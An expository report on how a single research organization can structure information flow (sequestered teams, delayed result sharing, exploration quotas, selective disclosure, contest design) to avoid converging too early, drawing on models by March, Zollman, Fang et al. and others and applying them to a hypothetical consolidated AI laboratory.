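# Designing information flow within one research organization to preserve exploratory diversity

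## Why one research organization may settle on an approach too early

A research organization with a hard problem usually has several teams and several candidate approaches. It has exploratory diversity when those teams pursue different approaches to the problem. Eventually it has to put most of its people behind whichever approach works best, but if it settles on one before the alternatives have had a fair test, it has converged prematurely. Economists, philosophers of science and organizational scholars have studied how this premature convergence happens, and many of the proposed remedies control who sees which results, and when.

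Teams under one leadership normally see each other's results, often within days. They share a budget and, in fields that need it, computing power, so a team whose approach currently looks weak competes for resources with teams whose approaches look strong. The same managers also decide everyone's promotions, so a researcher who stays with an unpopular approach risks their career as well as a scientific failure. An early failure in one team can therefore end a line of work in all of them, including teams that would have run the test differently and got another answer.

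An organization can be more likely to abandon a sound approach when all its teams rely on a single trial. Suppose a sound approach fails its first serious trial 30% of the time, because of a bug, a badly chosen setting or bad luck. If one of five teams runs the trial and all five act on the result, the organization loses the approach 30% of the time. If each team runs its own trial without knowing the others' results, and gives up only if its own trial fails, all five give up about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). However, the separate teams run five trials instead of one, and they are more likely to continue with a bad approach. If a worthless approach fails 90% of first trials, at least one of the five teams carries on with it about 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a single shared trial. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated. If all five teams use the same faulty dataset,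 separating them helps very little.

### Exploration and exploitation

The usual terms for this trade-off come from March (1991), *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploration covers search, experimentation, risk taking and discovery, while exploitation covers refinement, production, efficiency and execution. The two compete for the same resources. An organization that only explores collects undeveloped ideas and becomes good at nothing, while one that only exploits gets stuck with a mediocre method.

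March mainly argues that learning from experience pushes organizations toward too much exploitation and too little exploration. The returns from exploitation come sooner, with more certainty and closer to the people who did the work. Each gain in skill with the current method makes using it again more rewarding. Even when its members act sensibly, an organization can become so practiced at an inferior method that a superior one, with which it has little experience, looks worse in every comparison.

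*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a related bias called the hot stove effect. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they discover when they have overrated an option, but when they underrate one, they stop using it and don't get the evidence that would correct them. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options. Slower or less precise learning weakens it, but also makes people stay longer with options that really are bad.

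March built a small simulation to study the effect on a whole organization. Reality consists of 30 facts that nobody observes directly, each with two possible values. Fifty members start with random beliefs about these facts (right, wrong or no opinion), and the organization has an official doctrine, the "code", which starts blank. In each period, if a member's belief about a fact differs from the code and the code isn't blank on that fact, the member adopts the code's position with probability p₁, the speed of socialization. The code moves toward the majority view among members who are right about more facts than the code is, at a speed set by a second parameter, p₂.

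Members and the code always end up agreeing, but their shared beliefs are not necessarily true. Averaging over 80 runs, March found that the code's final beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly from the members and the members learned slowly from the code. This is because the code can learn only from people who still disagree with it. Fast socialization makes each member better informed in the short term but removes the disagreement that would have improved the code later. Moderate staff turnover partly made up for fast socialization because newcomers, though they knew less on average, knew different things.

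A mix of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) did better than a uniform population with the same average learning speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but most of the gain in individual knowledge went to the fast learners. No individual therefore has an obvious reason to volunteer as a slow learner, and the same probably holds for a team asked to stay with an unfashionable approach for another year. This is one reason an organization may need to design for diversity.

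In March's model, the code learns only from members who really are better informed. This is optimistic, because managers can see only who has succeeded so far. In the simulations of *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), agents prefer to copy theories that appear to outperform their own, and when this preference is strong, the community narrows to a few theories. Such communities are very good at discarding their worst theories, but the top quarter of what they produce gets worse.

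### Why rival organizations supply variety by accident

Separate organizations avoid some of this without trying. They hire different people, start from different hunches and keep results from each other for commercial reasons. When one drops an approach, a rival may not hear of it, or may think the first organization did the work badly. The AI industry has current examples. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 independent research laboratories founded over two years that had raised $23 billion between them. Some of their leaders had left large AI companies, where they would have had to win an internal argument to do the same work.

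Cohen and Klepper (1992), in *The Tradeoff Between Firm Size and Diversity*, argued that an industry of many small firms will try more approaches, while large firms will advance faster on each approach they try. They acknowledged that the argument was speculative. It assumes that firms choose their approaches independently, which they conceded is doubtful where research yields quick, public results, because rivals then imitate each other. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every release, so competition among them may produce less variety in approaches than the number of companies suggests.

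March's paper also gives a statistical argument for independent efforts. He compared one organization with several identical rivals, each drawing its performance from a bell curve. Against a single rival, the chance of finishing first depends only on the average. As the number of rivals grows, the spread of possible results matters more, and several independent projects may have an advantage over one coordinated effort even if their average is lower. March was writing about competition between organizations, but a similar logic applies inside one that can adopt the best result from any of its teams. With five independent teams, the best result is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If all five teams instead get the same result, the best is on average no better than the mean, so coordination has to raise the mean by 1.16 standard deviations to do as well.

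None of this explains why a single organization could not run five independent teams and coordinate them where that helps. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002) consider this objection in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* and accept much of it. Under one form of price competition, the total number of research projects in a market does not depend on the number of firms. And if each project either succeeds or fails, a monopolist with a fixed research budget divides it among projects in the way that is best for society. Under these assumptions, a single owner's incentives are not the problem.

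An organization's internal structure can reduce the number of projects it pursues. Farrell and colleagues model a hierarchy in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In their numerical example, a fifth of all proposals are good, and a reviewer approves a good proposal with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. With one level, 60% of the good proposals survive, but with three levels only about 22% do (0.6³). The surviving projects are better on average, with the share of good ones rising from about 27% to 46%, and when review costs nothing, more of it raises the chance that at least one firm succeeds. When each review costs 0.8 and a project costs 5, both the number of projects and the chance of any success fall with each added level, and beyond two levels the firms do no research.

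This problem is worse for a consolidated organization for two more reasons. In the version of the model where firms form a cartel, having fewer firms means that each has at least as many levels of review, and usually more, because each has more projects over which to spread the fixed cost of a hierarchy. Farrell and colleagues note that this derivation is heuristic. The model also assumes an endless supply of good projects. If only two or three approaches to a problem can work, wrongly rejecting one does much more harm than the model implies. One organization could in principle pursue as many approaches as several rivals do, but it would have to do so deliberately, against the tendency of its own review process.

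### The proposed mechanisms

Sequestered teams work on the same problem without seeing each other's results, and often without seeing each other's methods, until a fixed date or until every team has an answer. Management may see everything throughout. Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, simulated a related arrangement in which a firm splits its decisions between two divisions and later reunites them. When the firm's activities depended heavily on each other, the temporary split lowered performance in the short run but raised it in the long run.

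Delayed result sharing is a narrower rule. Teams may discuss tools and methods, but each team withholds its results from the others until a set date or milestone. The delay might last a few weeks, or until the team has repeated its experiment.

Under intermittent communication, teams alternate between withholding their work from one another and sharing it for as long as the project runs. This differs from the permanent, partial contact between subgroups that Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, found to work best in their simulations.

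In assigned dissent, someone is appointed to argue against the prevailing view, whereas genuine dissent comes from a person who actually disagrees. Assigned dissent delays the group's agreement until the decision-makers have heard the opposing case, but it withholds no information from anyone.

In an internal forecasting market, staff trade claims on future events, and the prices serve as probability estimates. If a claim pays $1 when a prototype passes its test by June, a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance that it will. The organization can keep research results open to everyone while hiding traders' identities from managers and colleagues, both while the claim is open and afterwards.

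For a budget period, an exploration quota reserves a fixed share of staff time, money or computing power for work outside the main approach. It withholds resources, rather than information, from the main approach. In some proposals, a lottery among projects that pass a basic check fills part of the quota, so that reviewers' taste does not determine every selection.

Mechanisms that withhold results are difficult to maintain in practice because people talk. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023) describes an analysis of communication inside a large astronomy collaboration with top-down governance. The analysis found smaller communities within a fairly dense network that was less hierarchical than most. A manager who wants to keep a result from another team has to account for contacts that the organization chart does not show.

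### Diversity, independence and freedom to object

People who discuss these mechanisms often conflate three properties that an organization can have separately. Diversity of approaches means that some teams pursue a different approach from the rest. Independence of judgments means that people form their beliefs separately, and in particular that each person makes an estimate before seeing anyone else's. Freedom to object means that people who disagree can say so without being penalized, and that their objections reach someone with the power to act.

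Suppose a director assigns two teams to two approaches, but everyone on both teams has read the same flawed report and believes the second approach is hopeless. The approaches are diverse, but the teams' judgments are not independent, and the second team will probably do half-hearted work. Four teams that run the same method in isolation are independent, so their agreement has some value as a check, but none of them will discover a different method. A laboratory may also welcome criticism in every meeting and still give all of its computing power to one approach.

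When people don't form their views independently, their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes how published scientific claims from centralized research communities were much less likely to replicate because the experiments behind them were not independent. People who don't feel free to object may also act on a wrong view even though they hold the right one. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who prefer to conform and finds that their communities generally do worse, through processes like the one that kept Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues from accepting that handwashing saved patients.

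Exploration quotas support only diversity of approaches, by keeping exploratory work going whatever people think of it. Sequestered teams directly support independence. They also support diversity if they start from different approaches or drift toward them, but nothing guarantees that they will. Delayed result sharing mainly protects diversity, by keeping one team's discouraging results from ending another team's work. It protects independence only until the results are released. Intermittent communication reduces both somewhat at each exchange but lets good ideas spread.

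Assigning someone to dissent supports freedom to object only in a limited way. It ensures that someone voices an objection, but it does not protect an employee who has a real objection and fears losing their job. Anonymous trading in a forecasting market lets people register disagreement safely, and prices can combine what many people privately know. But every trader sees the current price before trading, so their judgments are not strictly independent, and a market by itself does not fund alternative approaches.

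### The case of a consolidated AI laboratory

A consolidated AI laboratory would be a single organization that carries out most frontier AI development for a country or a group of countries. Proposals for one often invoke the Manhattan Project, an analogy that Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes as a guide to AI policy. Such a laboratory would remove most of the rivals that now supply variety by accident and place nearly all of the relevant computing power under one set of managers. If an early result led the laboratory to abandon a good approach, perhaps nobody elsewhere would have the means to pursue it.

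Nobody has built such a laboratory, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Mathematical models can show that a mechanism works under stated assumptions, but not how often real laboratories meet them. Experiments with people isolate cause and effect, but they usually last only hours, use tasks with known answers, and involve participants whose careers do not depend on the outcome. Experiments with AI agents let researchers rerun an entire project many times, though agents built on one model may all miss the same things. The records of scientific projects cover real work over months or years, but researchers can seldom compare a project with the same project run without the barrier. Company data can show whether market prices forecast well, but mainly on questions that resolve soon, and it often takes longer to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Government cases come closest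 to the secrecy and political pressure that a consolidated laboratory would face, but historians and commissions pick them largely because something went wrong.

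## Models of how communication affects the search for the better approach

In March's simulation, members of an organization learned from an official doctrine. In later models, researchers learn from the results of each other's experiments instead. A modeler can then vary how many of those results each researcher sees and count how often the group ends up with the better method.

### Zollman's model

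The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), built the most influential of these models on earlier work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. A group of researchers has an established method with a known success rate and a new method that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In his simulations the established method succeeds 50% of the time. The researchers know that the new one succeeds either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, but they don't know which. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better. Every round then has the same steps:

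1. Each researcher picks the method they currently think better and uses it 1,000 times.
2. Each researcher sees their own number of successes and those of their neighbors, meaning the people to whom the network links them.
3. Each researcher updates their belief by Bayes' rule. The belief rises if the results are more probable on the assumption that the new method is better, and falls if they are less probable.

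In Zollman's simulations, the new method is better than the established one. The researchers never use the method they think is worse just to learn about it. Using the established method provides no information about the new one, so if everyone switches to it, nobody produces the evidence that could bring them back to the new one. A run ends when this happens, which is a failure, or when everyone is more than 99.99% confident that the new method is better.

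He illustrates the danger with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results, each of which had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The probability that both would get such results was therefore 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4). When all four hear both results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now thinks the treatment is probably better, so nobody tries it again. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

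Zollman compared three networks, running each 10,000 times at each group size. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbors. A wheel is a ring in which one member is also linked to everybody, and in a complete network everyone sees everything. The ring found the better method most often but was the slowest, the complete network found it least often but was the fastest, and the wheel fell in between on both measures. He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found that the proportion of possible links present predicted success better than any other common measure of network structure. For groups of six, success rates ranged from 80% to 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

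Sparse networks do better because unlucky results reach fewer people. Zollman compared the complete six-person network, in which everyone sees everyone else's results, with the most reliable six-person network. After disappointing results for the new method, about four times as many people switched methods in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new method, that person was almost three times as likely in the complete network to abandon it in the next round.

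These success rates all come from runs in which the new method was better. When the established method is better, every network eventually settles on it, but sparse networks take longer. Limiting communication therefore slows an organization's decision on every new idea, but improves its chance of choosing the better method only when the new idea is the better one.

### The case of peptic ulcers

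Zollman later used research on peptic ulcers as a historical example, which *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) also discusses. In the early 20th century, some researchers blamed stomach acid for ulcers and others blamed bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach, based on biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers then gave up the bacterial explanation. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Researchers did not seriously return to the idea until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published their work in the 1980s.

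Palmer's single misleading study reached everyone, and afterwards hardly anyone collected the evidence that would have corrected it, much as in the model. But this is only one case, and Zollman chose it because it went wrong. Poor communication also did harm in this case. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, reportedly with great success, but could not publish his results. Circulating results more slowly might have weakened the influence of Palmer's study, but it would not have helped Lykoudis.

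### A worked example with four teams

The earlier five-team example compared a single shared trial with separate ones. Teams could also pool their results before deciding. Suppose four teams in one organization test a new method, which succeeds 60% of the time, against an established one that succeeds 50% of the time. A team that runs five trials permanently drops the new method if two or fewer succeed, which happens with probability 0.317. The right-hand column shows what happens under the same rules if the new method succeeds only 40% of the time.

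| How the teams decide | Good method (60%): all four teams drop it | Bad method (40%): at least one team keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the first team's 5 trials | 32% | 32% |
| All pool 20 trials and drop the method below 10 successes | 13% | 24% |
| Each follows its own 5 trials | 1% | 78% |

In both columns, pooling is better than following the first team, so sharing results isn't harmful in itself. As in the five-team example, separate decisions protect a good method best, but they are also the most likely to leave a team working on a bad one. The separation therefore has to end at some point, so that such a team can see the others' results.

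If the teams work separately for five trials each and then pool only those 20 results, the organization again has a 13% chance of losing the good method. Separation helps only if the teams that kept the method run more trials before pooling, so that the pooled evidence is better than it would have been without separation.

### When less communication stops helping

In Zollman's settings, it is extremely hard to tell whether the new method is better or worse. A researcher who uses it 1,000 times should see about 501 successes if it is better and 499 if it is worse. Chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction, so a round of results is misleading nearly as often as it is accurate.

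*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with success rates for the better method between 50.1% and 70% and with groups of 4 to 100. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below 2% when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and was zero at 52.5% and above. At 52.5%, the two hypotheses predict 525 and 475 successes in 1,000 trials, and the group nearly always gets the right answer however its members communicate. The paper reports similar results for a later version of Zollman's model, in which the researchers know neither method's success rate in advance.

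The ring's advantage also shrinks in large groups, while the extra time it takes grows. At Zollman's original success rates, 100 researchers in a complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. In a ring they found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. Fewer trials per round made the ring's advantage larger. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the ring in this model, so restricting communication there risks wasting time but not reaching a worse answer.

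The model's case for restricting communication is strongest when an organization has a handful of teams, can repeat each experiment only a few times, and is choosing between approaches of nearly equal merit. Many research organizations meet the first two conditions. The third is less certain, and when it holds, choosing the worse approach does little harm as long as the two stay nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that little is known about which real communities match which models. They also find it odd to withhold data when good data are scarcest. They would prefer researchers who keep testing both approaches, or a standard for how much evidence a group must have before it accepts or rejects a theory.

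One of their reruns supports the first of these alternatives. It used a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight researchers usually choose the method with the better record but try the other one with a fixed probability. The ring did better when that probability was 5%, and the complete network did better when it was 35%. Here too, the differences shrank as the methods became easier to tell apart. If someone is always testing the method that looks weaker, a misleading result can't end the search, so there is less reason to withhold results.

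### Semi-isolated subgroups

Zollman's simulated researchers choose between ready-made methods. A real approach consists of many smaller choices, and one team can copy only some of another team's choices. Simulations of subgroups inside an organization come closer to this. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006), an earlier version of their 2010 study, extended March's model to 280 people who each hold 100 beliefs about reality. Each person has six contacts, at first within their own subgroup. In each period, people adopt the majority view of the contacts who are outperforming them, with probability 0.3 for each belief.

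People in this model can see that a colleague is doing better, but not which of the colleague's beliefs are responsible. The beliefs can also depend on each other. In one version they come in blocks of five, and a person with four right and one wrong gets no credit for the block. A person who copies only some of a successful colleague's beliefs can therefore end up with a combination that doesn't work.

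Fang and colleagues then randomly rewired a varying share of the links to run between subgroups. The organization performed best in the long run when about 10% of the links were rewired this way. With more rewiring, people learned faster, but they lost their differences early and ended up with worse beliefs. Almost completely isolated subgroups learned most slowly and had the worst final results. In the 2010 version, Fang and colleagues report that moderate cross-group linking remained best across a wide range of problem complexity, environmental change and staff turnover.

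Near-isolation probably does badly here because people improve only by imitating someone better. When nobody in a subgroup has a contact who is doing better, learning there stops. In Zollman's model, researchers keep producing new evidence even when they have few neighbors, so a sparse network only slows them down. This difference suggests that isolation is safer for teams that can run their own experiments than for teams that depend on others for ideas.

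The two models also describe different causes of premature convergence. In Zollman's model, chance makes a good method look bad. In the model of Fang and colleagues, people measure each other's performance accurately, but the group still converges too early because everyone copies whoever is ahead. Collecting more data would solve the first problem but not the second. The second problem also appears in the 2026 simulations in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, where a strong preference for copying successful theories reduced the range of theories pursued.

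### Other ways to preserve diversity

Wu and O’Connor compare limited communication with other mechanisms that modelers have studied: stubbornness, confirmation bias, distrust between groups, industrial secrecy, the tendency of dominant groups to ignore marginalized ones, and deliberate funding of exploratory work. In the models they survey, each of these can improve the final answer by keeping people on different theories for longer, but each generally delays agreement. They ask which of them anyone should promote, given the side effects.

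Encouraging confirmation bias or stubbornness is risky because a little may help, but a lot leaves the community permanently divided. In Zollman's later work, stubborn researchers with few links to each other learned so slowly that they resembled a community that never agrees. Goldstone et al. (2023) found that intermediate degrees of exploration help useful beliefs spread, and concluded that it makes sense to pair a factor that favors exploration with one that favors exploitation. By that reasoning, an organization whose researchers are already stubborn should probably have them share more information with each other.

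In a model by Wu, a group that reads everyone's results but publishes none of its own reaches the truth more often. The other researchers have less evidence, so they spend longer on poor options, and the secretive group learns from that work. Wu and O'Connor regard such secrecy in industry as private exploitation of a public good and want companies to share their research, perhaps after a set period. Inside one organization, managers who see every sequestered team's results are in the position of the secretive group, but they can pass on what they learn.

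Wu and O'Connor judge that limiting communication among scientists would generally do more harm than good. Scientists want to talk about their work and have many places to do it, so to limit communication a community would have to hold fewer conferences, slow its journals or cut travel funds. Such limits would also violate the norm that academic scientists share their findings widely. If the problem turned out to be easy, they would only slow everyone down, and too strict a restriction might split the community into camps that never agree.

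Some of these objections are weaker inside a single organization. Managers can delay access to a results database without closing any conferences, and employees already accept limits on what they publish. However, managers often can't tell in advance whether a problem is easy, so they still risk slowing the work without any benefit. Medical research has a further difficulty, because the principle of equipoise allows physicians to enroll patients in a trial only while they are uncertain which treatment is better. An organization could keep its clinicians uncertain by hiding results from them, but it would be concealing evidence that could matter to their patients.

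### Assigning approaches and leaving communication open

A single organization can assign teams to different approaches and let everyone see all the results, which a scattered scientific community mostly cannot do. Wu and O’Connor describe an ideal of this kind, based on the mathematics of exploration, in which a small group of laboratories always tests the less promising alternatives and reports to everyone else. Researchers don't have to believe in an alternative to work on it. Wu and O’Connor doubt that academic science can achieve this, because scientists choose their own topics, so they propose that funding bodies approximate it.

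The four-team example shows why this may be better than separation. Suppose the organization commits each team to 25 trials of the new method, pools all 100, and drops the method if fewer than 50 succeed. It then loses the good method about 2% of the time and keeps the bad one about 3% of the time. Separate teams with five trials each had a 1% chance of losing the good method but a 78% chance of keeping the bad one. The commitment requires five times as many trials, but separate teams that stay with the method also keep running trials, and when the separation ends they may still have less evidence than the 100 pooled trials provide.

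The result depends on the organization keeping its commitment. If managers look at the pooled results after 20 trials and cancel the method whenever it has fewer than 10 successes, they will cancel a good method at least 13% of the time. Separation likewise has a weakness, because hiding results from teams protects an approach only if the teams decide what they work on. If managers see the early results and can move people, they can end the approach no matter how little the teams know.

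Assigning people to methods while keeping communication open is therefore the better remedy for the failure in Zollman's model, provided that managers stick to the assignments. It corrects the choice of method directly, while restricting communication does so by keeping people from learning about each other's results. Assignment may still not be enough in practice, for at least four reasons.

In these models, a trial is equally informative whoever runs it. But a team that watches a rival approach succeed every week while it works on one it considers hopeless may do the work badly. Wu and O'Connor acknowledge that scientists may be less productive and less focused when they aren't working on the projects they prefer. They also point out that researchers on unpromising topics are less likely to get credit for a discovery, and suggest compensating them. Withholding the rival's results for a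 while might help morale, which none of these models includes.

Teams with full access to each other's work can copy one choice at a time until their approaches differ only in name. Simulations by Fang and colleagues suggest that this can happen quickly. To prevent it, a manager who assigns approaches would have to specify which features each team must not change, but may not know which features matter. Experiments that assign starting points to teams of AI agents can test how well such differences last.

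*Options that nobody has thought of.* Managers can assign only the approaches they know about, and Zollman's model has a fixed list of methods. Wu and O'Connor stress that many scientific problems have no such list. A drug that is worse than its rival may be extremely useful in combination with another therapy, and a group that stopped studying it would never find out. For such problems, an organization may have to continue an approach even after good evidence shows that it is currently inferior. Managers would then have to justify the work on grounds other than its results, which may be hard to do under pressure.

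Assigning teams to different approaches creates diversity, but it does not make their judgments independent. Wu and O'Connor make an exception to their general view for temporarily isolating groups that will check each other's results, such as the Event Horizon Telescope's four imaging teams, because a mistake could otherwise spread from one team to another.

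## Models of when an organization should reveal results

A manager who assigns teams to approaches still depends on them to do the work well. Economists and computer scientists have modeled a harder case, in which teams choose what to work on and how hard to work. The person in charge, called the principal, can influence them only by choosing which results they see and how to reward success.

### Why full disclosure leads to herding

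Suppose each team picks whichever approach looks best so far, as the researchers in Zollman's model do. A trial of the neglected approach would inform every later team, but no team has a reason to accept a worse expected result to benefit the others, so they all choose the current favorite.

Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, summarize how often exploration fails when everyone sees every result. If teams initially expect one approach to succeed 60% of the time and another 50%, the chance that nobody ever tries the second is at least the difference, 10%. If teams start with some trials of both approaches and the two are close in merit, the lower bound on the chance that they never choose the better one again shrinks with the square root of the number of starting trials, so four times as many trials only halve it.

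### Showing each group part of the history

Immorlica and colleagues designed their remedy for online platforms that show customers each other's reviews, but its structure could apply to research teams. In their model, T agents arrive one after another. Each tries one approach once and either succeeds or fails. The principal decides whose results each agent will see before the first agent arrives, and so can't select results for what they show. An agent who sees a colleague's result also sees everything that colleague saw, so agents can take the data at face value.

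The simplest version has two levels. The first consists of many small focus groups, in which each agent sees all the earlier results from its own group only. These groups explore by chance. Suppose there are two approaches, each with a true success rate between one third and two thirds, and an agent who sees one approach fail once will switch to the other. The first agent in each group tries the favorite. If it fails, which happens with probability at least one third, the second agent tries the other approach. On average, at least a third of the groups therefore try both. Agents in the second level see the pooled results of all the groups and choose the approach with the better record.

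The scheme's regret is Tμ* minus the expected number of successes under the scheme, where μ* is the success rate of the best approach. With two levels, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent comes from balancing two losses. Running n focus groups reduces successes by an amount roughly proportional to n. Estimates based on n groups are off by about 1/√n, so the agents who rely on them lose about T/√n successes in total. The two losses are equal when n = T^(2/3).

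The two-level scheme explores the same amount whatever the early results are. If one approach is much better, most of that exploration is wasted, and if the two are close, it may be too little to tell them apart. Adding a third level between the other two corrects this. Each of its agents sees the pooled results of only some of the focus groups. When one approach is much better, it leads in every pool, so all of these agents choose it. When the approaches are close, one leads by chance in some pools and the other leads in the rest, so the agents split and produce more data on both. The scheme therefore explores more when the approaches are close, even though the principal fixed it in advance.

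With L levels, the exponent is 2^(L−1)/(2^L − 1), which is 2/3 for two levels, 4/7 for three and 8/15 for four. As L grows, it approaches 1/2, the best exponent that even a principal who could dictate every choice can guarantee. Over a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithms, two levels would lose about 10,000 successes, three about 2,700 and four about 1,600, compared with 1,000 at the limit.

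A research organization could not copy the three-level scheme exactly. For a million trials, the constants in the proof require about 14,000 separate pools of focus groups, which together would need more than a million trials. Immorlica and colleagues also found in simulations that exploration by chance takes many more trials when agents need several results before they abandon their initial opinion, as experienced researchers probably do.

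Their counterexamples are more useful to a manager. If everyone can see the first few results, the whole population may settle on the worse approach, even if the principal separates all the later agents. Complete isolation can also fail. If several agents start alone with the same initial preference, they all try the same approach, and the next agent to see their results has plenty of data on that approach and none on the alternative. The scheme still works if some results leak between friends, provided the leaks stay local. By this logic, a laboratory should keep its earliest results from spreading widely, but let people within each group share everything.

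### When hiding successes helps

In the focus-group scheme, all that agents give up by running a trial is the chance of a better result. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) adds costly effort that the principal can't observe and the possibility that the project is infeasible. The principal wants a single success and has a fixed prize to award. A team that fails becomes less confident that success is possible, and its confidence falls further if it learns that the others have failed too.

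They explain the idea with two teams and two periods. For illustration, suppose the project has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, a team that works has a 60% chance of succeeding in each period. The prize is 100, and each period of work costs a team 9. Both teams work in the first period. The table gives a team's expected reward for working in the second period if it has failed and has heard of no success.

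| | Whole prize to the first success | Equal shares for all who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes announced at once | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Successes hidden until the end | 4.8 | 9.9 |

In this example, the second period is worth its cost only if successes are hidden and the prize is shared equally. When successes are public, a team that has failed and hears of no success knows that the other team has failed too, and the estimated chance that the project is feasible falls to 14%. When successes are hidden, there is a 17% chance that the other team has already succeeded. In that case the project must be feasible, and a second success still earns 50 under equal sharing. A second success would earn nothing if the whole prize went to the first, so hiding results without sharing the prize makes the incentive weaker than it is under open disclosure. Hiding and sharing together raise the chance of solving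 a feasible problem from 84% to 97%.

In their general model, λ is the rate at which a working team succeeds if the project is feasible, w is the prize, c is the cost of effort and N is the number of teams. Among contests that pay an earlier success at least as much as a later one, announcing successes at once and giving the whole prize to the first is best when λw/2 < c. Hiding successes and sharing the prize equally is best when λw/N > c, meaning a team would keep working even if it knew all the others had succeeded. Between these cases, the principal should stay silent until a certain number of teams have succeeded.

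Hiding results also has no benefit if everyone knows that the project is feasible, or if each team's approach succeeds or fails for reasons unrelated to the others. Hiding is therefore most useful when the teams' approaches all depend on the same uncertain premise. It keeps people from giving up on that premise too early, but does not make their approaches differ.

Other contest models reach different conclusions about disclosure because they assume different incentives. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) concludes that full transparency is best when the organizer wants more effort, as in research and development. In its model, contestants react to how much effort others have made but don't learn from them whether the goal is feasible. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) considers a leader who needs one more breakthrough and a chaser who needs two. The chaser never gives up earlier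 if the organizer hides the chaser's first breakthrough instead of announcing it.

### A silent period before disclosure

Many projects have milestones, so the principal can also decide when to reveal partial progress. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir) models two competitors who must complete two stages, the first of which may be impossible. News that one competitor has completed the first stage encourages the other's effort by showing that the stage is possible, but also discourages it by showing that a rival is ahead.

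Under immediate disclosure, each day without an announcement makes both competitors more doubtful that the first stage is possible. If the principal never discloses progress, a competitor who keeps failing may quit even if the other has already completed the stage. Bimpikis and colleagues show that withholding news of progress for a time and then releasing it can be better. Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare call this delay a silent period if participants know in advance when they will hear about their opponent. During a silent period, a lack of news is not evidence of failure, and when the period ends, news of a success may reach a discouraged team in time to keep it working.

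Whether revealing progress helps depends on how uncertain the first stage is. If everyone already knows that the stage is feasible, news of a rival's progress can only discourage the team that is behind. The benefit also requires a real milestone whose completion provides information about the whole project. Milestone prizes can serve the same purpose, because a team that claims one reveals its progress to the principal, and announcing the award reveals it to everyone else.

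### Rivals who hide their dead ends

Secrecy about failures can waste a lot of research effort. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research and can switch to a safe but less valuable one. Successes are public, for instance through patents, but failures are private. A firm that finds the risky line to be a dead end switches without telling its rival, which goes on wasting time on it. Firms strictly prefer to hide a dead end if the safe line has any value, and gain nothing by hiding it if the safe line is worthless.

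This secrecy about failures can cause duplicated work, because one firm keeps working on a line that the other knows to be worthless. It can also cause premature convergence, because a firm that has seen no patent from its rival may begin to suspect that the rival found a dead end and left, and so abandon a good line. The less productive firm is always the one that leaves early, and with full information neither firm would.

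As a contrast, Akcigit and Liu cite the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited others to work openly on an unsolved problem on his blog. In 37 days, 27 mathematicians contributed more than 800 comments and solved a more general version of the problem. Akcigit and Liu say the work went quickly because nobody had to repeat another person's failed attempt. This is one successful case, and the participants had no prize to protect. For competing firms, Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect payments in advance and use them to reward anyone who reports a dead end.

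### Different rules for failures and successes

Halac and colleagues recommend hiding failures in some cases, while Akcigit and Liu want firms to reveal them. These recommendations are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. In Halac and colleagues' contest model, a failed attempt lowers confidence in the project but never proves it impossible, whereas a dead end in Akcigit and Liu's model is conclusive. A laboratory could therefore circulate conclusive failures at once and delay inconclusive ones. Teams that know they will hear of every dead end immediately also have less reason to take a colleague's silence as bad news.

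Whoever decides which failures are conclusive can be wrong. Palmer's biopsies, for example, seemed to prove that bacteria did not live in the stomach. A reasonable safeguard would be to circulate the method with the negative result and treat the approach as closed only after a second team has repeated the test with different tools. The organization should tell everyone immediately about bugs in shared software or errors in a shared dataset, because otherwise all the teams would make the same mistake.

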